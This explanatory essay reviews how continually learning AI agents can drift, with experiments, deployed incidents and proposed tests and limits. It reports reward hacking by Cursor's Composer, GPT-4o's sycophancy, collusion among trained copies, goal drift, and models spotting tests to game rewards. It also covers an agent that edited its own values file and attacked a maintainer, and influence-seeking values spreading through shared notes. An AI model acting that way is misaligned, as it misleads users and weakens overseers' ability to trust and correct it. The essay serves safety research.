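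The memory result is harder to interpret because the experiment compared an agent that had notes on legitimate programming with one that had no notes. The lessons in the notes may have weakened the agent's refusals, or any long text about completing coding tasks might have had the same effect. Giving another agent an equally long text without lessons would help separate the two explanations.

In another test, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 sets of past experiences in which a shortcut had earned good feedback, then gave each model a case where the shortcut would do harm. One medical agent had learned that patients liked reassurance, and advised someone with a gunshot wound to take deep breaths. Leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the harmful shortcut in more than 60% of cases. Without the memories, no model did. Telling the models to treat memories only as references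 reduced the average rate from 71.8% to 51.4%. The experiences were written to mislead, so these rates don't measure how often ordinary records would lead models to choose harmful shortcuts.

Tools can carry a mistake forward, as notes can. An agent might write a program to unpack a harmless archive, save it, and later use it on an archive designed to overwrite system files. Across 25 such pairs of tasks, eight models handled the later task unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. The researchers also offered agents software containing hidden malicious code. The best model refused 7.3% of it, but refused 69.0% when the prompt told it to check for safety. The malicious-code test measures how easily an agent can be fooled on a single occasion, not how experience changes its behavior.

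### Trained habits that rewards wear away

*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether experience could undo a trained habit. The researchers trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B, to use a programming tool when solving mathematics problems. One copy learned from pairs of good and bad answers (DPO) and another by reinforcement learning (GRPO). The researchers then had the models work through easy problems, adding each decision and reward to their context, and tested them on hard ones.

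A model lost 0.7 units for using the tool and 0.2 for solving a problem without it. A correct answer earned 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5.0 on a hard one. If a model can solve the easy problems either way, it gains a net 1.0 without the tool and 0.5 with it. On a hard problem, the tool is worth the extra deduction of 0.5 if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 0.5/5.0, or 10 percentage points. A model that learns from easy problems to avoid the tool may therefore be wrong to avoid it on hard ones.

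| Model | Tool use on hard problems, at first | Tool use after five rounds | Accuracy at first | Accuracy after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B without the extra training | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |

Reinforcement learning had made the model more likely to use the tool, but after five rounds the trained model used it less than the model without that training. Accuracy fluctuated from round to round, so the fall in tool use is the clearer result. Tool use is a matter of efficiency, and a refusal to deceive people might be harder to weaken.

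Another of their experiments involved rule-breaking more directly. After training that discouraged collusion, eight copies of a model each decided in every round whether to collude. Each colluder's capital grew by 20% if at least four colluded and shrank by 20% if fewer did, while the capital of those who stayed out didn't change. Every agent could see what the others had done in earlier rounds.

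On average, an agent gains from colluding when the chance of success is above 50%. To succeed, an agent that joins needs at least three of the other seven to join too. If each of them joins independently with the same probability, the chance of success passes 50% when that probability passes about 36%. In this game, copies trained by reinforcement learning began with a collusion rate of 35.7%, almost exactly at that threshold, compared with 76.8% for copies without the training.

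In one game among the trained copies, five colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. When success required six or eight colluders, early attempts failed and collusion usually died out. The same training could therefore seem to fail or succeed depending on the first round, at least in these short games.

Training held up better in a bargaining game where each agent's role was to push a shared number up or down. Over six rounds, copies trained with DPO kept following their roles, while untrained copies increasingly abandoned them. The effect may have lasted because the training examples came from games of the same kind.

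### Bad examples in context

Bad examples in a model's context can cause the same emergent misalignment as narrow training. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it matters how the examples are presented. The prompt contained eight pieces of reckless advice about money or extreme sports, presented either as the model's own earlier answers or as excerpts from documents. The model then answered 64 questions, many on unrelated topics.

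Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time when the advice was presented as documents, and the share was about 30 percentage points higher when the same advice was presented as earlier answers. For example, when a user asked about loneliness after moving abroad, the model that had seen reckless answers recommended cutting off the user's existing social support, while the model that had read the same advice in documents suggested learning the language gradually and building a community.

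Asking the model to continue in the style of the text removed the protection. With the financial advice, the rate for documents rose from zero to 68%. The same request had no such effect when the text contained good advice, so the effect required both bad content and a reason to imitate it. A developer message telling the model to treat the text as untrusted evidence reduced the rate to zero in every attack the researchers tested.

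The effect also varied between models. Grok 4.1 showed it, but imitated bad text much less when it appeared as tool output. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no difference between the two versions.

These results matter for memory design. A system that stores full transcripts gives the agent examples of its own past behaviour, which some models may continue. A note such as "on 3 June the assistant deleted a failing test, and the user objected" presents the same event as information rather than as an example. The experiments used a single prompt, not a working memory system, so how agents would respond to stored notes is an inference.

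### Biased notes

An evaluator's preferences can also end up in an agent's notes. In *Memory Contagion*, Liu (2026) had a model write four answers to each question and used an evaluator that favoured long answers to pick one to store. A second agent then answered new questions with the stored answers in its context, although its own evaluator had no such preference. Liu measured how much the scores of the second agent's answers differed from those of an agent with unbiased notes.

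The difference was 13.18 for DeepSeek V4-Chat and zero for the newer DeepSeek V4-Pro. It was also zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6, though Liu ran that test only once. Summarising the notes reduced the difference for V4-Chat to 2.03, probably because summaries are shorter than the answers they replace.

The paper's abstract makes the effect sound more general than it was. It also gives a figure for a bias towards citing authorities, but that figure came from a single run, and 15 later runs found no effect. Those later runs are not very informative either, because on general questions the evaluator scored answers about equally however many authorities they cited, so the stored notes may never have contained the bias. The unit of measurement is also unclear. Liu defines scores as lying between 0 and 1, so the difference could not exceed 1 on that scale. The experiment is best read as a sign that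 some models copy the style of their notes.

### How many notes do harm

A developer can measure the effect of a note by removing it. Huang and Ma (2026), in *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents*, published in October, did this for four memory systems. They split each system's notes into single claims, removed one claim at a time and ran later tasks again. The contribution of claim a is

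Δ(a) = 𝔼[score with all claims − score with all claims except a],

where the average 𝔼 covers the later tasks in which the agent would have seen the claim. If an agent scores 0.60 with all its claims and 0.66 without a, then Δ(a) is −0.06. The researchers called a claim harmful if the whole 95% confidence interval for Δ(a) was below zero.

| Memory system | What it stores | Database tasks | Cohort tasks | Codebase tasks |
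|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | Facts from past interactions | 11.7% | 13.4% | 12.5% |
| ACE | A playbook that it keeps updating | 20.2% | 18.9% | 23.1% |
| Trace2Skill | Skills drawn from records of past tasks | 32.7% | 28.8% | 26.0% |
| SkillOpt | Skills drawn from records of past tasks | 25.9% | 26.1% | 28.0% |

Between about an eighth and a third of the claims were harmful. If no claim had any effect, only about 2.5% would be classed as harmful by chance. Some claims depended on information the agent no longer had, some didn't fit the later tasks, and others were out of date. The system that mainly stored facts had the fewest harmful claims, perhaps because a fact about one case extrapolates less from the evidence than a general method does.

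Removing claims one at a time can miss harm. If two notes give the same bad advice, removing either one changes nothing, so both look harmless. The test also measures only task scores, so if the shop in the refund example scored its assistant by customer ratings, the note "refunds end complaints" would count as helpful.

Huang and Ma propose storing claims according to the evidence for them. An agent can immediately use a fact it has observed directly, such as the name of a database column, but can use a generalisation only after later experience supports it. Adding this rule to two of the systems improved their average scores on all three kinds of task, though sometimes only slightly. The rule would have delayed the refund note but might not have stopped it, because each satisfied customer would have counted as further support.

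### Goal drift over long tasks

An agent can also stray from its goal during a single long task, a problem researchers call goal drift. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had agents act as portfolio managers in a simulated stock market. The agent's instructions set one goal, such as maximising profit, while news reports and emails contained pressure to pursue another, such as reducing carbon emissions. None of the messages contained a direct order to change goals.

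The researchers compared each agent's investments under pressure with those it made without pressure. If an agent put 80% of its budget into stocks that served its goal without pressure, but 60% under pressure, its drift score was 0.2. All four models drifted to some extent. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens when its instructions were strongly worded. Drift seemed to come partly from the models' growing tendency to repeat patterns in the text as the text got longer.

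Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models, which showed almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure. They then gave each model the history of a weaker agent, GPT-4o mini, that had already drifted, and asked the model to take over. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift. Versions that reasoned before acting did better, but only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently in all the trading tests. Some models identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly but failed to sell the stocks they had inherited.

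An agent's own history can have the same effect. In another test, the researchers changed the goal in the instructions halfway through, from profit to lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit, while the GPT and Gemini models switched at once. When a company replaces the model behind an assistant but keeps the assistant's notes, testing the new model with an empty history would not show whether it copies the old model's mistakes.

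Inherited drift was weaker in a simulated emergency room, where most models recovered. This may be due to the simpler task of putting patients in order. The goal may also have affected the result, because agents had instructions to put insured patients first but faced pressure to treat the sickest first. Drift would therefore have brought them closer to what many people consider right.

*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) suggests that drift depends on the values involved. Coding agents broke their instructions more often over time when pressure favoured a safety-related value, such as security over convenience. One possible explanation is that the pressure pushed the agents towards a disposition to protect security that they had already inherited from training. However, one model, Grok Code Fast 1, drifted away from protecting privacy.

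### When an agent simplifies its values

In these experiments, a reward, an example or outside pressure changed what an agent did. An agent might also change its values by thinking about them. The AI researcher Richard Ngo uses the term value systematisation for an agent coming to see its old values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. For example, a person who cares about honesty, fairness and kindness might conclude that all three matter only because they increase happiness.

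Suppose a coding assistant has to follow instructions, keep code secure and meet deadlines. After many conflicts between these goals, it writes a note: "All of this serves the goal of delivering working software, so choose whatever delivers it soonest." The rule might seem like a good summary because it agrees with 97 of the assistant's last 100 decisions, but the other three might be the ones in which security prevented a disaster. If the assistant stores the rule, it may follow it in later sessions without repeating the reasoning.

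*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that agents are likely to reflect on their goals in this way. Questioning goals is useful in ordinary work, because an agent has to ask whether a subgoal, such as fixing a minor bug, is worth the effort. Several situations could extend this habit to its main goals:

- **Conflict.** The agent can't be fully helpful and fully harmless at once, so it decides which matters more.
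- **Encouragement from the developer.** Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models expresses the hope that Claude will examine its values and come to endorse them.
- **Unclear preferences.** The agent faces a situation that nobody anticipated and has to work out what people would want.
- **A new picture of the world.** The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded that personal identity is less fundamental than most people think, and argued that we should therefore care less about the boundary between ourselves and others. An AI that changed its mind about the nature of consciousness might likewise revise its view of whose welfare matters.

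An agent with persistent memory can store such conclusions, so one unusual line of thought could affect months of work.

A common reply is that agents may reflect only on means. An agent can judge a subgoal by asking whether it serves the main goal, but it has no similar test for the main goal. A developer could also train it to accept instructions and correction without asking whether they are worth following. This reply is strongest for an agent with one clear goal. Most assistants have several, and when these conflict, the agent can use one to judge another.

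Another reply is that reflection may do no harm if the agent starts with good values. People who think carefully about honesty often become more committed to it, and Anthropic appears to expect a model's values to be more robust once the model has examined and endorsed them. The essay itself suggests that deep character training might keep reflection from overturning good motives. But reflection can also lead people with ordinary moral views to extreme conclusions, and small differences in starting values might grow into large ones.

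An agent might even end up with a simpler goal without ever reflecting on the old one. This could happen if it relies on its own summaries and they drop prohibitions much more often than they drop descriptions of the task.

There is little direct evidence on any of this. A researcher could give copies of one agent the same rules and a long series of tasks in which the rules conflict. Some copies would store general principles, and others only facts about the tasks. All would then face new cases in which the original rules gave a clear answer. If the copies with stored principles broke the rules more often, the researcher could read their notes to see whether a simpler goal had replaced the rules.

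### Values that spread through shared notes

Several instances of a coding assistant can already work on one task and read the same instruction file. If agents come to share larger stores of notes, a value that one agent acquires could spread to the others. Different models can already learn lessons about tasks from each other's notes. In Tablan and colleagues' experiments, notes written by Claude Sonnet 5 raised Mistral Large's success rate by 22 percentage points, and notes written by Mistral Large raised Sonnet's by 7 points.

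Whether a value spreads depends on how often sessions that read about it pass it on. Suppose 50 sessions read a note before someone deletes it. If 1% of them adopt the note's value and write a new note promoting it, each note leads to an average of 0.5 new ones, and the value dies out. If 3% do so, the average is 1.5, and the value spreads until most sessions have encountered it or someone intervenes.

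The AI safety researcher Alex Mallen, whose argument the essay on continual learning adopts, thinks dangerous values have an advantage in spreading through agents' notes. An agent that wants long-term influence has a reason to make later agents share its aims, so it will promote them in its notes, while an agent that only wants to finish today's task has no such reason. Even if both values were equally common at first, the desire for influence would spread further. This process could also combine with other changes. For example, an agent might pick up a bad habit from its rewards, turn it into a general principle by reflecting on it, and then pass the principle on.

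The evidence for parts of this process is indirect. Collusion spread among Han and colleagues' agents through a shared record, and several of the models Menon and colleagues tested continued another agent's drift. But those agents copied behaviour they had seen succeed or that filled their context, and there is no sign that any of them tried to spread a value. The newer models in Liu's experiment didn't even pick up a preference for long answers. Copies of the same model may also return to the tendencies they started with, as chains of learners do in the mathematical models. Whether that would help or harm depends on those tendencies.

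Staff could look for this kind of spread by searching a shared store for notes about what later agents should value. In a safe experiment, researchers could plant a harmless preference, such as always recommending a particular file format, in the notes of one agent out of a hundred. In half of the trials, they would add a request to pass the preference on. After several weeks, they would count the agents that held the preference to see whether it had spread and how much the request affected the spread.

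## What deployed systems have shown, and what tests before release can predict

The agents in laboratory experiments on memory mostly worked through tens of tasks. Deployed systems learn from many more people over much longer periods, but nobody runs them as experiments. Outsiders learn about them mostly from companies that explain their own mistakes and from people who publish what happened to them.

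### A flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces part of the change to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the new signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

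The other changes included better use of memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. To see how two harmless changes can add up to a harmful one, suppose that a frank answer scores 0.9 for quality and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.9. If w is the weight that training gives to approval, the flattering answer wins when

0.7(1 − w) + 0.9w > 0.9(1 − w) + 0.5w,

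which means when w is above 1/3. If w starts at 0.1 and each change adds 0.15, either change alone leaves it at 0.25, and the frank answer still wins. Both together raise it to 0.4. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI has not published the real weights.

The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. But a trial that measures users' approval is badly suited to catching a model that has learned to seek approval too much. OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, the technical term for this kind of flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because the measured results were good.

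OpenAI released the update on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. That night staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. They could do this quickly because everyone used the same model and the company had kept the old one. OpenAI later added tests for sycophancy and promised to block launches over bad behaviour even when the metrics look good.

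This was a single update that OpenAI chose to make, so it was not strictly continual learning, but a model that learned from the same ratings every day would have the same incentive. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI admits that it focused too much on short-term feedback and neglected how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

### Coding models that learn from live use

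Jackson and colleagues report that Composer, the coding model that Cursor updates from live use, twice learned to avoid bad scores instead of doing better work.

In the first, Composer learned to produce broken tool calls. A tool call is the text a model writes to have the software read a file or run a command, and Cursor originally discarded any training example in which the call was invalid. Suppose a good result scores 1 and a bad one −1. On a task where Composer succeeds 30% of the time, a real attempt scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, while a broken call gets no score. Training would then make real attempts at such tasks less likely without penalizing broken calls, so the share of broken calls would grow. Cursor solved the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

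In the second, Composer began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it could not lose points for code it had not written. Asking is often right, so a reader of any one conversation might have seen nothing wrong. Staff noticed because they monitored how often Composer edited code, and they changed the reward function to stop the edit rate from falling.

A drop in activity can be an improvement. Cursor also uses live data to train Tab, which suggests code as a programmer types. Cursor reported that a new version of Tab made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and saw fewer unwanted ones. Staff could not have told from a graph of activity that doing less was an improvement in Tab but a defect in Composer.

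Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks easier to catch. A model that cheats in a simulated task just gets a higher score, whereas people who need working code complain when it cheats. This is plausible for faults that users dislike, but users in OpenAI's trial liked the flattering model.

More companies are now selling agents that adapt to their users. The start-up Noeri's website, *The plural of intelligence*, advertises AI that learns from every task, failure and correction, though it may do this by revising its tools and skills rather than its weights. Meta announced a long-running personal agent in September 2026, and Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that users can customise how it communicates.

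### Personas that users carried between chats

A behaviour can also outlast a conversation when users copy it into the next one. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Adele Lopez, 2025) describes "spiral personas", characters that ChatGPT played for some users. The personas typically claimed to have awakened, and wrote at length about consciousness, recursion and spirals. Lopez found them by reading the posts of hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts.

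Users passed the personas on through two kinds of text. A "seed" is a short prompt meant to bring out such a persona in a new chat. A "spore" is a fuller record of one persona, which lets a user restore it later or move it to another company's model. Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, a later version, and about half worked. This is another case of values spreading through shared notes, with people doing the copying.

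Lopez found almost no such cases before January 2025 and a sudden rise at the start of April. The flattering update came too late to have started that rise, so Lopez mainly suspects an earlier update, from 27 March. On 10 April, ChatGPT began remembering past chats, and users credited this with helping, but that was also after the rise began. The cause can't be determined from dates alone, because people also learned about the personas from one another.

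The wave subsided in August 2025. OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 7 August and brought it back a few days later after users campaigned for it. Some users had already given up their personas, most often because the chatbot had told them a lie too obvious to accept. New cases continued to appear, and the saved texts remained online, where no company could withdraw them. Lopez recommends that developers exclude such texts from training data, since some users posted them hoping to influence future models.

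The comparison with parasites is disputed. One commenter objected that people who believe they are helping a conscious being have an ordinary reason to post its messages. On this view, Lopez's account is like a description of Christianity that covers the Bible's style but not Christians' beliefs. Lopez replied that a persona can harm its user whatever the user's motives, and that many users were also acting on an inflated sense of their own importance. The later essay *Persona Parasitology* notes that the comparison had so far described the personas but predicted little about them.

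*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined complete conversations instead of public posts. The logs contained 391,562 messages and came from 19 people whose chatbot use had harmed them psychologically, according to the users or their families. One user asked for a message that would preserve the chatbot's personality despite the company's safeguards, then pasted it into many chats and kept refining it. Across the 19 logs, more than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21.2% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient.

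Such claims of sentience were much more common in longer conversations. The claims may have kept people talking, or the model's safeguards may have weakened as conversations went on. The researchers excluded logs with no evidence of delusions, so the figures don't measure how the same models behaved with other people.

### An agent with an editable personality file

Agents built with OpenClaw, the assistant from the homework experiment, keep a file called SOUL.md that describes their personality and values. According to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, an agent reads the file at the start of every session. The default version includes an invitation for the agent to revise it.

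In early 2026 an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun offered code to Matplotlib, a widely used charting library. When Scott Shambaugh rejected the code, the agent researched him and attacked him in a blog post of about 1,100 words. Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reproduces the agent's instruction file, which described it as a "scientific programming God" and told it "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". The file also contained the rule "Don't be an asshole", which evidently did not prevent the attack.

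It is unclear who wrote those lines. The agent's anonymous operator may have made it combative from the start, and several misspelled lines look human-written. Or the agent may have made itself combative through a series of edits. Other lines resemble a model's writing, and the operator did not know when the two instructions entered the file. The agent had also spent time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where it could have picked up ideas.

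Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person pretending to be an agent wrote it. Shambaugh's best guess is that the operator supplied some of the file and the agent added to it. A dated copy of each version would have answered most of the question of who wrote which parts. The operator also switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did.

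The agent later published an apology but left the attack online. The operator told it to "act more professional" and kept it running for six days after the attack. The agent stopped only after Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down.

### What the cases leave out

| Case | What the system learned from | What changed | Who noticed | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Users' ratings, among other signals | It became more flattering | OpenAI and users, within days | OpenAI restored the previous version |
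| Composer | Rewards based on live use | It produced broken tool calls and made fewer edits | Cursor's staff | Cursor changed how it scored the model |
| Spiral personas | Prompts, saved texts and possibly chat memory | A character persisted across chats | Users and outside observers | Many users stopped, and OpenAI briefly withdrew GPT-4o |
| MJ Rathbun | A personality file that it could edit | Unclear, since nobody knows how it behaved at first | The person it attacked | The operator shut it down |

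None of these cases had a comparison group to show how the system would have behaved without learning. MJ Rathbun might have attacked Shambaugh even with the default file. A researcher could test this by giving 100 agents an editable file and another 100 a locked one, sending them all the same rejections for a month, and counting the hostile replies from each group. OpenAI did compare the new GPT-4o with the old one before launch, but did not measure flattery.

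The cases also provide little evidence of frequency. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025. If 1,000 of them had posted about spiral personas, that would be one in 500,000. A share that small might reflect a rare effect of long use, or just the variety of people in a very large group. But the count would miss anyone who kept a persona private.

Companies also choose what to disclose. Jackson and colleagues described problems that Cursor had found and fixed, but could not describe any it had missed. OpenAI did not announce the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it explained the update in detail only after rolling it back. A sudden, embarrassing change is much more likely to become public than a slow one that users barely notice, so published cases probably make drift look faster and more visible than it usually is.

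### Why test results expire

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative uses an imaginary assistant called CodeBot to illustrate the problem. CodeBot passes its safety tests, then updates its weights based on users' reactions. Sometimes it refuses a request and the user objects, "I'm a security professional, I need this for penetration testing." Most people who say this are telling the truth.

Suppose that 97 out of 100 such users are honest and three are not. All 100 are happier if CodeBot gives in, so it gets the same reward for helping the three as for helping the others. Over thousands of conversations, it learns that giving in after an objection is rewarded, and it refuses less and less, even if nobody attacks it.

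Suppose that before release, evaluators made 300 harmful requests and CodeBot refused them all. They could be about 95% confident that it complied with fewer than 1% of such requests. If the true rate were just under 1% and doubled every month, it would reach about 64% after six months. With 3,000 requests and no failures, the evaluators could lower the limit to 0.1%, but a rate just under that would still reach 1% in a little over three months. The doubling rate is invented, but the example shows why a more precise test at release isn't enough: the evaluators would also need to know how fast the agent changes.

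CodeBot could also drift by learning to exploit software flaws, because honest security researchers discuss them with it all day. It might also learn to recognise tests and behave more cautiously in them. Something similar already happens in training. Cursor's Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes tell that an environment is fake and then tries tricks to get a better reward.

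If an agent learns from its tests, testing it more often may teach it to pass them rather than to be safe. Evaluators can avoid this by testing a copy with its learning switched off and then discarding the copy. Even then, the agent may have learned from its ordinary work what a test looks like.

The Oxford essay suggests looking inside the model as well. If researchers knew which internal features produce refusals, they could check after every update whether those features were still intact, and might catch damage before the model's answers changed. But current methods describe a network with fixed weights, and researchers don't yet have mature tools for following a mechanism while training alters the network around it.

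### Testing how an agent changes

In May 2026, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues proposed in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* that evaluators study how an agent's behaviour changes over time as well as how it behaves at the start. They distinguish three levels of continual learning, which match the three routes of context, stored text and weights. Their definition of continual learning excludes one-off releases such as the GPT-4o update.

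Let zₜ stand for everything an agent retains at time t, including its context, notes and weights. Its response to an input x comes from a probability distribution

p(y | zₜ, x),

where y is a possible response. In a frozen system z never changes, so the same question always draws on the same distribution. In a learning system, the answer also depends on what has happened to the agent since its release.

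Nobody can interpret much of z directly, so Pacchiardi and colleagues summarise it in a behavioural profile, b. The profile covers what the agent can do and what it tends to do, such as how often it refuses or how honest it is. An ordinary test before release measures only b₀, the first point on the trajectory b₀, b₁, b₂ and so on. The profile can change unexpectedly after that. In one of their examples, developers rewarded a model for a "Nerdy" personality, and it began to mention goblins more often.

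Their first tool is a sandbox that simulates long use. Evaluators might put 200 copies of CodeBot through six simulated months of work. They could write some of the tasks in advance, have simulated users react to the agent's answers, and sometimes let the agent choose what to do next. At regular intervals they would pause the learning, measure each copy's profile, and then resume the learning. This would produce 200 curves showing, for instance, how the refusal rate changed.

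The second tool is a monitor that forecasts later behaviour. Developers would train it on sandbox records of an agent's state, what the agent experienced next, and how it behaved afterwards. During deployment, the monitor might estimate a 15% chance that the refusal rate of one copy of CodeBot will fall below an acceptable level within a month. It should also report its uncertainty and alert staff when an agent is becoming harder to predict. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite an early example by Bigelow and others, who used a Bayesian model to predict how a language model's behaviour shifts as evidence accumulates in its context.

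The proposal is a research agenda, and existing benchmarks cover only narrow parts of it. One difficulty is that a sandbox can miss rare failures. If one copy in 1,000 goes wrong, a sandbox with 200 copies has an 82% chance of showing no failures, yet about 1,000 copies would go wrong in a deployment of a million.

A sandbox would also depend on imperfect simulations of users. Jackson and colleagues say that the user is the hardest part of a coding environment to simulate, which is one reason Cursor trains on live use. The profile also has to include the right traits. A sandbox built in early 2025 could have run GPT-4o through years of conversation and still missed the flattery if nobody had measured it.

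### Small differences and several end states

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe two obstacles that might keep even a good sandbox from predicting how agents will behave after release. The first is that learning agents, like the weather, might be sensitive to small differences. Weather is hard to forecast far ahead because tiny errors in measuring today's conditions grow until they make the forecast unreliable.

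A simple rule shows the effect. Suppose an agent's caution is a number x between 0 and 1, and that each session changes it to

4x(1 − x).

Two copies start at 0.400 and 0.401, a difference too small for most tests to detect.

| Sessions | First copy | Second copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.401 |
| 1 | 0.960 | 0.961 |
| 3 | 0.520 | 0.512 |
| 10 | 0.298 | 0.997 |

The two copies are still close after three sessions. After ten, one is fairly incautious and the other almost completely cautious, although both followed the same rule and the rule has no randomness. Measuring the starting point more precisely would only delay the divergence. Real agents don't follow this rule, and nobody has shown that their long-term behaviour is chaotic in this sense.

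The second obstacle is that an agent may have several possible end states, which mathematicians call attractors. Suppose an agent picks three of its old notes at random and does what most of them describe, acting either cautiously or recklessly. It then replaces its notes with records of what it did. If a share x of the notes describes cautious behaviour, the share in the next round will be about

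3x² − 2x³,

the probability that at least two of the three notes are cautious. Starting from 60%, the share rises to 65%, 72%, 80%, 90% and then 97%. Starting from 40%, it falls to 3% in the same five rounds. If every copy in the sandbox began above 50%, all of them would end up cautious, and evaluators would have no sign that the reckless end state existed. The collusion games of Han and colleagues were similar, in that early success or failure largely decided where the group ended up.

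Users can make an end state harder for an agent to leave. Some who liked their spiral personas restored the personas whenever a new chat began without them. Users can also help an agent leave a bad state by correcting it, so the outcome depends on them as well as on the agent's learning rule.

Both obstacles are easier to demonstrate than to rule out. Evaluators can demonstrate sensitivity with one pair of copies that diverge, and another end state with one run that ends somewhere new. To rule either out, they would need to know something about every state the agent could reach, including those an attacker might steer it into.

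Pacchiardi and colleagues respond that developers can choose learning rules that are easier to predict. One option is a contractive rule, which shrinks the difference between two copies at each step. The zebra finches' song followed such a rule in Fehér and colleagues' model. A contractive rule makes forecasting easier because all copies converge on the same end state, but they do so even if that state is bad.

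### Methods that assume a fixed model

In *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2026), Stephanie Chan, who worked with Ku on the experiments with small transformers, lists the methods that depend on a model staying the same. The first group is safety tests before release. Developers run benchmarks, have experts try to provoke bad behaviour, and publish the results in a model card, a document that describes what a model can and can't do. The European Union's AI Act and a US government framework require or recommend such documents. The results may not hold once the model changes, and the tests cost too much to run continuously.

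The second group consists of the methods that first train a model to be helpful and harmless, such as reinforcement learning from human ratings. Chan argues that this training is too large and expensive to repeat after every change.

Cursor, however, runs reinforcement learning and a set of tests several times a day, though for one product and with much narrower aims than full alignment training. This is feasible because all its users share one model. Chan imagines each of the 500 largest US companies having a model that updates every minute. That would produce 500 × 1,440 = 720,000 new versions a day, and if testing one version took an hour, 30,000 computers would have to run tests around the clock. Whether repeated testing is feasible may therefore depend more on how many copies learn separately than on the fact that they learn.

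Chan names two methods that might still work. One is to check a model's inputs and outputs while people are using it. Small classifiers that read the model's internal activations can do this about as well as a separate language model, with a fraction of the compute. But Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that a monitor tuned to the release checkpoint may raise false alarms as the agent changes, or miss new kinds of failure.

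The other is metamorphic testing, which checks whether answers are consistent instead of comparing them with an answer key. A self-driving car, for example, should obey the traffic laws equally by day and by night, even after the laws have changed. A similar test for flattery would show an assistant the same business plan twice, once as the user's work and once as a stranger's, and compare the ratings. The test would remain valid as the assistant learned more about business, because it requires only that the two ratings match. Chan cautions that researchers have not yet applied either method to models that keep learning, and that the two are probably not enough even for models that stay the same.

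## Methods for limiting what a deployed agent learns

A developer can restrict what an agent learns and undo some of the changes, even if nobody can predict how the agent will behave after months of learning. Each restriction also prevents some useful learning.

### Penalties for leaving the release checkpoint

A developer can keep a model close to its release checkpoint by subtracting a penalty from its reward during later training. Let π₀(y|x) be the probability that the release checkpoint gives answer y to request x, and π(y|x) the probability that the updated model does. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures the difference:

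KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y|x) log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)),

where the sum covers all possible answers. Training with a KL penalty maximises

𝔼[r] − β KL(π‖π₀),

where r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the release checkpoint refuses one kind of risky request 90% of the time, and users reward compliance with 1 and refusal with 0. Without the penalty, training would push the model towards complying every time. With it, the best trade-off between reward and penalty multiplies the checkpoint's odds of complying by e^(1/β). Those odds are 1 to 9, so the model ends up complying 23% of the time if β is 1, 45% if β is 0.5 and 86% if β is 0.25.

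The developer also has to choose which version of the model to measure distance from. If each update penalises distance from the previous version, every update multiplies the odds of compliance again. With β at 1, the model then complies 94% of the time after five updates, whereas the figure stays at 23% if every update penalises distance from the release checkpoint.

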